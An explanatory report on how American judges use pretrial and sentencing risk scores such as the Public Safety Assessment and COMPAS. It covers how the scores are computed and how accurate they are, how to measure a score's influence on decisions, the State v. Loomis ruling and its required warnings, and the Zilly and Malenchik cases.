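# How judges use pretrial and sentencing risk assessment scores

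## Risk scores in criminal courts and how to tell agreement from influence

A risk score, in a criminal court, is a number or a band (such as "high") that ranks people by the chance of some future event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. A formula computes it from facts like age and criminal record. Many American courts give judges such scores and describe them as advisory, which means that the judge may consider the score but does not have to follow it. A 2019 survey, which APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites, found that close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used a tool of this kind before trial, and that nearly 50% had brought one in within the previous five years. (APPR is Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that trains and advises courts on these tools.)

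A judge may rely on a risk score even when it is only advisory. But decisions that match the scores don't prove that the judge relied on them, because the judge may never have looked at the scores.

### Release before trial and sentence after conviction

Courts use risk scores mostly at two points. The first is soon after an arrest, when a judge or a lower judicial officer, such as a magistrate or commissioner, decides whether the person is released before trial and on what terms. The law still presumes the person innocent at this point. The second comes months later, if the person is convicted, when a judge sets the sentence.

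The first decision is often very quick. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a commissioner saw roughly 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. The commissioner had the charges and a sworn police account of the incident. A prosecutor talked about the charges and the person's record, and a public defender talked about home, family and work. Sometimes the commissioner looked up the record on a computer.

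The commissioner then chose between two kinds of bond. A signature bond requires no money up front and in practice works much like release on recognizance (ROR), the usual American term for release before trial without payment. A cash bond requires the person to deposit the full amount before release, so a person who can't afford a high one may stay in jail until the case ends.

Judges in other places have less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies four Utah counties where the judge makes this first decision from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file contains the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the judge can also search criminal history online. One might expect a score to matter more when the judge has so little information.

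At sentencing, the judge has more time and more documents, chiefly the presentence report, which covers the convicted defendant's background. Risk scores can inform the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the sentence, and restrictions such as electronic tagging, according to *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022). But the judge is also punishing a past act and perhaps trying to deter others, so a prison sentence for a low-risk person does not necessarily mean that the judge disbelieved the score.

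### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool whose scoring rules are public, which makes it a good example to examine. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded its development. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to find the facts that best predicted misconduct before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide.

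APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, all of them about age, the current charge and past dealings with the courts. Nobody has to interview the defendant. Different subsets of the nine feed three separate predictions: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Each factor earns points, and the points come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much a factor raises the odds of an outcome while holding the other factors constant. The developers rounded those estimates to make scoring easier, as the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp explained in a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The points appear in full in a study of the tool in the Portland area of Oregon by Lovins and Magnuson (2026), *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*:

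| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | 1 if 20 or younger and the current charge is violent |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any prior conviction | 1 | 1 for any prior conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | (same point as above) | 1 | (same point as above) |
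| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second step converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The third total becomes a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is "yes" at four or more points.

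A hypothetical 21-year-old defendant has a new theft charge, another case pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. For failure to appear, the defendant gets 1 point for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. Those 4 points convert to a score of 4. For a new arrest, the defendant gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert to a score of 5. The violence total is 2 points, which is too low for a flag. If the defendant were 23, the new-arrest total would be 5 points and the score would be 4.

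Recommendations on release or detention come from a local table, not from the PSA itself. The table is called the decision-making framework (DMF) or, in newer documents, the release conditions matrix. Local officials write it, and it converts each combination of scores into a recommendation on release, supervision, or both. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere. However, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) point out in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that people with identical scores can face different release conditions in different places, because local policy and resources differ. San Francisco, for instance, raises the supervision level for certain charges regardless of the scores.

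Multnomah County goes further and keeps the scores out of the release decision. Its judges use the table only after they have decided to release someone, to set how closely to monitor that person. Monitoring ranges from no reporting to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit. The county also leaves the violence flag off the report that judges see because it was concerned the flag would misinform them.

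In places like Dane County and Utah, judges receive a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind those inputs, and the DMF recommendation. The document therefore includes facts about the defendant's criminal record as well as a prediction, and either could change a judge's mind.

### COMPAS

Northpointe (now Equivant) developed COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, in 2004 and sells it by subscription. According to *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a fact sheet from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, the assessment has 137 items and takes about an hour to complete, including an interview. The items cover family, work, living situation and attitudes as well as criminal record. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of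 COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) divides the ten-point scale for failure to appear, for example, into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10).

Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections staff. *State v. Loomis*, the leading ruling on such scores at sentencing (reproduced by California Courts), describes the tool's purpose as helping a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. In that case, though, the sentencing judge received the COMPAS assessment as an attachment to the presentence report. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' training slides, *COMPAS*, list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not.

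*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes both tools as simpler than "artificial intelligence," the term people often use for them. The PSA is a rounded regression. The COMPAS formula is proprietary, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it too is close to a simple weighted sum.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually grade these tools by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1.

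*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, with AUCs that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report as ranging from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, including COMPAS, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. An AUC of 0.65 means that if we compare one person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the tool ranks the first as higher risk 65 times in 100. It does not mean that 65% of the tool's predictions come true, or that any person has a 65% chance of the predicted outcome.

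Desmarais and colleagues call their results "good to excellent" and Fazel and colleagues call theirs poor to moderate, though the two ranges largely overlap. These labels therefore don't help much in judging how good the results are.

Severson and colleagues studied 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found an AUC of 0.713 for failure to appear, near the top of the usual range. Outcome rates at each score are easier to grasp: 90% of people with a score of 1 made their court dates, compared with 48.5% of those with a score of 6, the highest-risk group. The violence flag was less predictive, with an AUC of 0.584. About 13% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with about 5% of the rest.

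The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the stated risk matches what happens. It measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool could double everyone's stated risk and keep the same AUC. Researchers rarely check calibration. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in just two of 36 studies, both of a tool for sex offenders, and in one of those the tool had predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. Even on the PSA's fixed scale, the same score can correspond to different risks in different places. A failure-to-appear score of 6 went with a missed-court rate of about 51% in the New Mexico sample and 43% in Multnomah County, where Lovins and Magnuson found a lower AUC of 0.633.

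At this level of accuracy, a judge who departs from the score because they know something the formula leaves out will sometimes be right, but one who departs on a hunch will often be wrong. The accuracy figures don't show which of these judges do, or whether they pay attention to the score at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that how well a tool predicts is a separate question from how it affects a judge's decisions.

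### A score, a recommendation or a default

A tool can reach the judge in three forms, all of which a court might call advisory.

A judge may receive only a risk score, such as 8 out of 10, and have to decide what, if anything, follows from it. This form is hard to study because the score comes with no recommendation for the judge to follow or reject.

A judge may receive a score with a recommendation, which is an action, such as release or cash bail, that a local rule attaches to the score. Dane County uses the PSA and its framework this way. New York City does the same with its eight-factor assessment. *Updating the Data* (2026), from CJA, the agency that interviews defendants there, explains that the final score guides a release recommendation. A judge who receives a recommendation can visibly depart from it, towards leniency or severity, and this is called an override.

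The recommendation can also be the legal default, which takes effect unless the judge gives reasons for doing something else. The judge still makes the final decision, but departing from the recommendation takes effort and leaves a record that others can read.

The second and third forms can be hard to tell apart in practice. Dane County's framework recommended a supervision level as well as a type of bond. Commissioners could set the level themselves but rarely, if ever, did. When they didn't specify one, the pretrial services office applied the recommended level, even though no law made it binding.

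### Agreement is not influence

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to calculate. It is the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. The quantity of interest is the tool's influence, which is the change in decisions caused by showing the judge the score or recommendation. The two can differ greatly.

In a hypothetical court, a tool recommends release for 80% of defendants and something stricter for the other 20%. A judge who never sees the recommendations releases 75% of defendants, chosen at random. The recommendation and the decision are both release in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases, and both something stricter in 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. The agreement rate is therefore 65%, even though the tool has no influence on the judge.

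If that judge released everyone, agreement would rise to 80%. When a tool mostly recommends release, a more lenient judge would appear to follow it more closely, even without reading its recommendations. This matters in real courts because release is often the usual outcome even without a tool. In Dane County, 72% of arrestees received only a signature bond between 2012 and 2016, before the PSA was introduced in 2017.

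Judges and the formula both consider criminal records, so even without influence they agree more often than they would if judges chose at random. APPR's *PSA Research* summarises a study in Pierce County, Washington, in which researchers retrospectively scored people booked into jail in 2017 and 2018, before the county adopted the PSA. People with lower scores had been more likely to be released, even though the court had no PSA scores to consult.

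So an agreement rate needs a comparison, namely the agreement rate in similar cases where the judge did not see the tool:

influence = agreement rate with the tool − agreement rate without it

If the judge in the example agreed with the tool 72% of the time after starting to receive it, the tool's influence would be 72 − 65 = 7 percentage points, because the judge would have agreed 65% of the time without it. The best way to measure both rates is to randomly choose which cases come with a printout, as researchers did in trials in Dane County and Utah.

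This subtraction gives only the *net* movement towards the recommendation, so a difference of zero is weaker evidence of no influence than it looks. Suppose a judge sees the printout in 100 cases. In 10 of them, it leads the judge to follow the framework's recommendation and release someone who would otherwise have been held on cash bail. In another 10, the framework also recommends release, but the judge notices a missed court date on the printout that would otherwise have been overlooked, and sets cash bail instead of releasing the person. Twenty decisions have changed, but the agreement rate and the release rate are the same as they would have been without the printout. A researcher would find the change only by splitting up the cases, for instance by whether the printout listed a missed date. The subtraction also misses changes within a category, such as an increase in a cash bond from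 $500 to $5,000.

### Automation bias and the missing outcomes

A judge who learns something from a score and changes a decision is using the score as intended, so influence is not in itself a fault. Critics usually worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available information. In Dane County that information would include the defendant's job, family and years in the area, none of which the PSA counts. A high agreement rate cannot show automation bias, and neither can a large influence on its own. Better evidence comes from cases where the judge follows the score even though the rest of the file clearly supports a different decision. Judges can also make the opposite error of distrusting a tool in every case.

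To tell whether a judge was right to follow or override a score, researchers need to know what the defendant would have done if released. They can observe this only for defendants who were released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge jails the defendants with a score of 3 who have made threats and releases the others with a 3, who then behave well. The jailed defendants might not have behaved as well, because they had made threats, which the score leaves out. Researchers therefore cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

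Counting changed decisions avoids this difficulty because courts record a decision for everyone, jailed or not. The difficulty remains for anyone judging whether the changes were improvements.

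## State v. Loomis and the warnings it requires

In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis argued that judges should never consider a COMPAS risk score when they choose a sentence. On 13 July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that argument and let his sentence stand. But it limited the use of such scores and required every presentence report containing one to carry a set of written warnings. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

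### The plea, the scores and the sentence

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis was the driver. Loomis said he drove the car only later that evening. The state charged him with five offences, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious ones, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin means the judge may still consider them at sentencing. The two convictions carried a maximum of 17 and a half years.

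A corrections officer then prepared a presentence report and attached a COMPAS assessment. The assessment put Loomis in the high band of the ten-point scale for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It also listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

A high bar means that a person ranks high against a comparison group. Freeman (2016) explains in *Algorithmic Injustice* that Northpointe built these groups from more than 30,000 assessments at prisons, jails, and parole and probation agencies, and that a person's score shows which tenth of the group they fall in, with 10 being the highest. The judge can't tell from the score how many people in the top tenth went on to commit another crime, which Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, complained about in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015).

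The presentence report recommended using risk scores to identify people who would benefit from treatment programmes and to decide what supervision should focus on. It cautioned that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", or whether someone goes to prison.

At the sentencing hearing in August 2013, the prosecutor cited the high scores anyway, as factors in choosing the right sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

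The score was one part of Horne's explanation of the sentence. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Wall, Blanco and colleagues, 2017), a filing by federal government lawyers, describes how Horne discussed Loomis's criminal record at length, along with his patchy work history and treatment needs, and faulted him for playing down his part in the crime.

### What the judge said afterwards

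Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. At the first hearing on that request, in July 2014, Horne said that judges "consistently get training" to use COMPAS in choosing between prison and community supervision. Rosenberg emphasized this remark because it sounds much like the use the presentence report had warned against. If Horne described the training correctly, Wisconsin judges' training conflicted with the warning in their paperwork.

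At a second hearing, in January 2015, the defence called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist. The state called no witnesses. Thompson testified that Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments plan budgets and match people to programmes, and that a sentencing judge doesn't know which population the tool is comparing the defendant with. In testimony that Rosenberg quotes at length in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2016), he added that COMPAS itself might not overestimate a defendant's risk, but a judge might after looking at the report, because the bar charts at the top could easily sway them. The charts could overshadow facts particular to the defendant that the judge would otherwise have weighed. This concern is close to the worry about automation bias, and it would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool.

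Horne denied the request. He said that he had worked through the usual sentencing factors and then noted that the score agreed with them. He said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

That amounts to claiming that the score had no influence, which is very hard to check. Horne sentenced Loomis once, with the score in front of him, and made the claim almost 17 months later. He may well have been right, since a long record and a serious crime could easily have led to the same six years. But a judge can't be sure what sentence he would have given without seeing the score. Rosenberg cited an earlier Wisconsin ruling, *State v. Travis*, under which a judge's later denial does not settle whether the judge relied on disputed information.

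### Loomis's three arguments

Loomis made three arguments on appeal, all based on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state will follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty.

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis said he couldn't check a score whose formula was a trade secret. He relied partly on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence after reading parts of a presentence report that the defence never saw. Bradley thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis and Horne had the same copy of the COMPAS report. Loomis could check the 21 answers, correct any errors, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

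This answers only part of the complaint. If the report listed 12 arrests instead of eight, Loomis could point out the error, but he couldn't argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because he didn't know how much it gave them. It was also somewhat unclear which inputs the formula used. Thompson testified that the bars for general and violent reoffending were based only on criminal history, current age and age at first offence, while Northpointe's own guide also mentioned criminal associates and substance abuse. Wall and colleagues, who thought the Wisconsin court had reached the right result, noted that nothing in the record showed whether the 21 answers were all of the inputs. They also conceded that a secret method could contain a flaw that a defendant "cannot effectively counter" with other evidence.

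Bradley found conflicting studies on how well COMPAS predicts reoffending. A New York study had reported satisfactory accuracy. A 2007 review for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same system found it reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Nobody had completed a study on a Wisconsin population. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the science, so it passed these doubts on to sentencing judges as warnings.

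Loomis also argued that COMPAS had led the court to sentence him as a member of a group rather than as an individual. The guide from COMPAS's own makers describes risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

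Bradley agreed that a sentence would be open to challenge if the score were the determinative factor. But she thought that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge more information about the defendant, which helps in tailoring a sentence. The corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and Bradley expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. Her argument therefore depends on judges being willing to depart from the score. If they almost never did, Loomis's description of sentencing by group would be fairly accurate.

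Wisconsin forbids judges to base a sentence on gender. COMPAS takes gender into account, but the two sides disagreed about how. Loomis said the tool counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise men's scores. The state said it scores everyone the same way, then ranks men against men and women against women.

The difference matters because the second method can lower a man's score. Suppose a man's raw total is higher than those of 85% of all offenders but only 75% of male offenders. He gets a 9 when ranked against everyone and an 8 when ranked against men. Freeman reports that Northpointe had four male comparison groups and four female ones, which fits the state's account, although the formula could use gender in both ways.

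Without settling the dispute, Bradley held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as courts, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought a claim under the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not rule on one.

### What judges may and may not do with the score

The court allowed judges to treat a COMPAS risk score as a relevant factor in:

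- diverting low-risk people who would otherwise go to prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether the authorities can supervise someone safely and effectively in the community;
- setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and the responses to violations.

Judges may not use a COMPAS score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when assessing whether someone can safely stay in the community, but it may not be the determinative factor. A judge who considers the score must explain other factors that independently support the sentence.

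Bradley wrote that judges should not use the score to decide how severe a sentence to impose, because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter, and the chance of a future arrest has no bearing on what a person deserves for a past crime.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. Suppose two defendants with equally serious crimes and similar records are both on the borderline between prison and probation, but one scores 2 and the other scores 9. The judge decides from the scores that only the first can live safely in the community, so the first gets probation and the second goes to prison. This is a permitted use of the score, and the judge has other good reasons for either sentence, but the score is still why one defendant is in prison. The judge has obeyed the rule if "determined" means that the score decided the matter by itself, but has broken it if the word means that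 the score made the difference. The court didn't choose between these readings, and only the first leaves much room for the uses it allowed.

### The five warnings

The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS risk assessment to include a written notice. The notice must list the limits on use, and it should give the judge five warnings:

1. Northpointe has invoked its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
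2. The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as having a higher risk of reoffending.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
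5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These were the warnings as of 2016. Bradley wrote that the notice should change with the evidence, so a Wisconsin validation study, for example, would mean removing or replacing part of the fourth warning.

Horne had seen none of the five warnings in 2013. The court upheld the sentence anyway, because the presentence report had included a caution against using the scores to set severity or to decide on prison. The court also accepted Horne's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score, concluding that he had given it "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had weakened the challenge by acknowledging at oral argument that Loomis would not be contesting the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

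This part of the ruling gives reason to doubt that written warnings do much. The presentence report Horne received contained a plain caution, yet he named risk assessment tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. He may have mentioned the score only in passing, as the court concluded, or the caution may have failed. Rosenberg wrote in his reply brief that the state no longer argued that Horne hadn't relied on the score. One hearing can't settle which account is right, but it shows that a judge can receive a warning, cite the score anyway and have the sentence upheld.

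### Considering a score and relying on it

All the justices agreed on the result, but two of them wrote separately.

Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack was concerned about the difference between relying on COMPAS and considering it. The lower court had asked whether judges may *rely* on COMPAS, and the majority mostly answered that they may *consider* it, but sometimes used the words interchangeably. Roggensack cited dictionary definitions in which relying on something means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, while considering it means observing, contemplating or weighing it. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS along with other factors, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

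A judge who reads the sentence straight off the score is clearly relying on it, and one who glances at the score and moves on clearly isn't. Most of the interesting cases lie between these. If a judge weighs a factor, it must sometimes be able to change the sentence, or there would be no point in weighing it. So permission to consider a score allows it some influence, and Roggensack didn't say how much influence amounts to relying on it.

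Wisconsin law also had another meaning of "rely." Under *Travis*, as Rosenberg set it out, a judge has relied on inaccurate information if the judge gave it explicit attention and it formed part of the basis for the sentence. Horne's remarks come much closer to this meaning than to Roggensack's, because he mentioned the score and gave it as a reason but didn't place full confidence in it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson was more troubled by how little the court knew about COMPAS. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining its product, but the court refused over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the defendant. This would have demanded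 more of judges than the majority's rule, which requires them to give reasons besides the score but lets them do so without addressing whether the score should be trusted.

### The US Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision in October 2016. According to U.S. Supreme Court (2016) docket entries, the justices asked the federal government for its views in March 2017, received its brief in May and declined to hear the case on 26 June. The one-sentence order, *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017), gives no reasons.

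By refusing to hear the case, the Supreme Court left open whether the Wisconsin court was right. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition* (2017) observed that the question of secret algorithms at sentencing would have to wait for another case. Wall and colleagues had advised the justices to turn this one down. They thought that risk scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention someday, but that Wisconsin had approved only narrow uses and any error was probably harmless, given Horne's statement about the sentence. They added that a secret score might raise due process concerns if it fed into a sentencing table or set a presumptive prison term. Their defence of the ruling therefore depended on the score having a small role.

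### How a warning is supposed to work

Bradley expected the warnings to help judges assess how accurate a score is and how much weight to give it. The judge is supposed to read the notice, trust the score less, give it less weight and decide mainly on other grounds, but each step can fail. A judge may skim a notice that appears in every report, or may read it and agree with it but still be unable to ignore the number.

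*Harvard Law Review*'s *State v. Loomis* (2017), an unsigned comment on the case, predicted that the notice would be ineffective. One of its objections is that the warnings encourage doubt without telling judges how much to discount the score. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a judge, going by the rest of the file, puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40%, and believes that people with the same COMPAS score reoffend 70% of the time. If *w* is the weight that the judge gives the score, from 0 to 1, then

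estimated risk = (1 − *w*) × 40% + *w* × 70%

Suppose also that the judge will grant probation only if the estimate is below 50%. Without any warnings, the judge would have given the score a weight of 0.8, for an estimate of 64%. After reading the warnings, the judge cuts the weight to 0.5, but the estimate is still 55% and the defendant still goes to prison. A colleague who cuts the weight to 0.2 gets 46% and grants probation. Both judges took the warnings seriously, and neither can tell from the notice whether they discounted the score too little or too much. Real judges don't do this calculation, and they would have trouble doing it because the bars don't come with the 70% figure.

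Most of the warnings required by Loomis don't indicate whether a score is too high or too low. A tool that nobody has tested in Wisconsin, or whose weights are secret, might overstate risk or understate it. Only the warning about minority offenders suggests that some scores are too high, and it's difficult to act on. A judge who discounted only Black defendants' scores would be taking race into account in sentencing, which Wisconsin law forbids, and discounting everyone's scores equally would leave the disparity unchanged.

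That warning is also vaguer than the evidence behind it. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Freeman reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, ProPublica found COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe and some outside researchers disputed the analysis, so the court had grounds for caution. But the phrase "raised questions" doesn't indicate whether the reported gap was two percentage points or 21.

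Judges have much less to test in a COMPAS score than in a defendant's account of the facts. Defenders of the ruling can fairly point out that judges handle doubtful evidence every day without a formula for discounting it, and sentencing judges do have wide freedom in what they consider. Horne, for example, had two accounts of who was in the car during the shooting, and he gave more weight to the prosecution's because he thought it fitted the facts better. But he could test Loomis's story against the timing, the places and the other evidence. Rosenberg found that, according to the corrections department's own manual, even the officers who carry out the COMPAS assessments had no training in how the answers affect the result.

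The *Harvard Law Review*'s second objection is that most judges lack the means to evaluate the tool. It cites Abrahamson's account of the oral argument: if the state's highest court couldn't work out how COMPAS operates after full briefing, a trial judge with a one-page notice is unlikely to do better. The usual answer is that the defence can do some of the testing. Defendants can correct the inputs and, as Wall and colleagues stress, present evidence that the score is a poor guide in their case. That protects well against a wrong arrest count. It also helps when something outside the formula has changed, such as a new job or a completed treatment programme, but it does little against a badly built formula.

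The comment also argues that judges face pressure to rely on the scores. Professional bodies have endorsed risk assessment and some states require it at sentencing, which suggests to judges that the tools are sound. The training that Horne described is consistent with this argument. The comment also cites anchoring, the tendency to let an available number pull a later judgement towards it, even when the number is a poor one. A judge could sincerely discount a score and still give a longer sentence than they would have given without seeing it. This claim is a prediction, because the comment draws it from general research on decision-making and cites no study of judges reading the *Loomis* warnings. Researchers have since tested the warnings experimentally.

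### Whether giving reasons limits the score

The remaining dispute is about the words "not determinative", which critics can fairly say rule out very little. A score could add two years to a sentence, or tip every borderline case towards prison, without being the only thing the judge considered. The ruling's main protection here is that judges must explain what else supports the sentence. A higher court can read those reasons, and having to write them may make a judge think harder about the rest of the file.

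But the reasons a judge is most likely to give overlap heavily with the facts behind the score. Horne cited Loomis's criminal history and his record on supervision. Northpointe's guide describes the risk scores as based largely on criminal history, and the questions attached to Loomis's report covered arrests, probation and parole. So when Horne said that COMPAS corroborated his view, he was largely looking at the same facts a second time. A high score still adds some information, because it shows how a record like Loomis's compares with other people's.

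The overlap also makes the duty easy to satisfy. Almost anyone with a high COMPAS score has a record that a judge could cite as an independent reason for a severe sentence. The judge could therefore give the same explanation whether or not the score influenced the decision.

Some critics would therefore go further than warnings. Freeman calls for a moratorium on COMPAS at sentencing. The *Harvard Law Review* suggests excluding tools whose methods are secret, or using them less until there are more studies. Wall and colleagues list Ohio, Indiana and Missouri as states that already had published risk assessments for sentencing in 2017. Publishing a tool's method would let a defence lawyer challenge how it weights the answers as well as the answers themselves. It would also remove the first of the five warnings and make the others easier to investigate, but a judge would still have to decide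 how much the score should count.

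## What judges say on the record and what appeal courts can check

Judges usually explain a sentence aloud in court, and appeal courts work from the transcript. When a defendant challenges a risk score, the transcript is often the only evidence of how the score affected the sentence. Judges rarely say outright that a score changed the sentence, but one Wisconsin judge did in 2013.

### Paul Zilly's sentence

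Paul Zilly stole a push lawnmower and some tools in Barron County, Wisconsin. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of violence and medium risk of reoffending in general. "When I look at the risk assessment," Babler said at the sentencing in February 2013, "it is about as bad as it could be." He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

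A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing and didn't like the idea of basing a decision on it alone. In November 2013, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. "Had I not had the COMPAS," he said, he would likely have given "one year, six months".

By Babler's account, the score added six months to the sentence. Even without it, he would have given 18 months, which is longer than the year in jail that the prosecutor had recommended. ProPublica presents the case as almost exactly what a state lawyer had said courts should avoid, a judge basing a sentence directly on the score. Babler's figures suggest the score had a smaller effect than that, though six more months in prison is still a lot for stealing a lawnmower.

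Babler's statement is more believable than the one in *Loomis* that the sentence would have been "exactly the same". Babler was admitting that a score had lengthened a sentence he had imposed, while a judge who denies any influence is protecting the sentence from challenge. But Babler was still guessing, since he said "likely" and made his estimate nine months later, after hearing Brennan criticise this use of the tool.

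### Transcripts with two readings

More often, a judge only mentions the score in a list of reasons. Anthony Malenchik, a 20-year-old in Indiana, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report included the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), an assessment in which a probation officer rates a person's criminal record, work, family, friends and attitudes. Malenchik scored 41, in the high-risk category. A second test, the SASSI, indicated a probable substance dependence disorder. Judge Les Meade sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

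Meade mentioned the two tests twice. The first time, he put them between remarks about Malenchik's criminal history. The second time, the court reporter left out the punctuation, so the transcript can be read two ways. Meade may have said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI", which would make the scores a reason to think Malenchik dangerous. Or he may have said that the risk was quite high and, separately, that the tests showed some things to work on in treatment, which would make the scores a guide to helping him.

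The Indiana Supreme Court, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), acknowledged that it didn't know which Meade meant. It upheld the sentence because he had given plenty of other reasons, including Malenchik's record, his dishonesty and the fact that he was on probation at the time of the crime. The court held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and should not determine the total length of a sentence. But it encouraged judges to use scores in deciding how a person serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it, and it required no warnings.

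Even with that distinction, a score can affect how long a defendant spends in prison. If a high score persuades a judge not to suspend two years of a six-year sentence, the defendant faces six years in prison instead of four, even though the total sentence is the same length. The rule also limits how much a low score can help a defendant. In *J.S. v. State* (2010), summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a defendant appealing two child-molesting convictions argued that the judge should have treated a relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating. The court took up the case alongside *Malenchik*, under which no score counts as mitigating.

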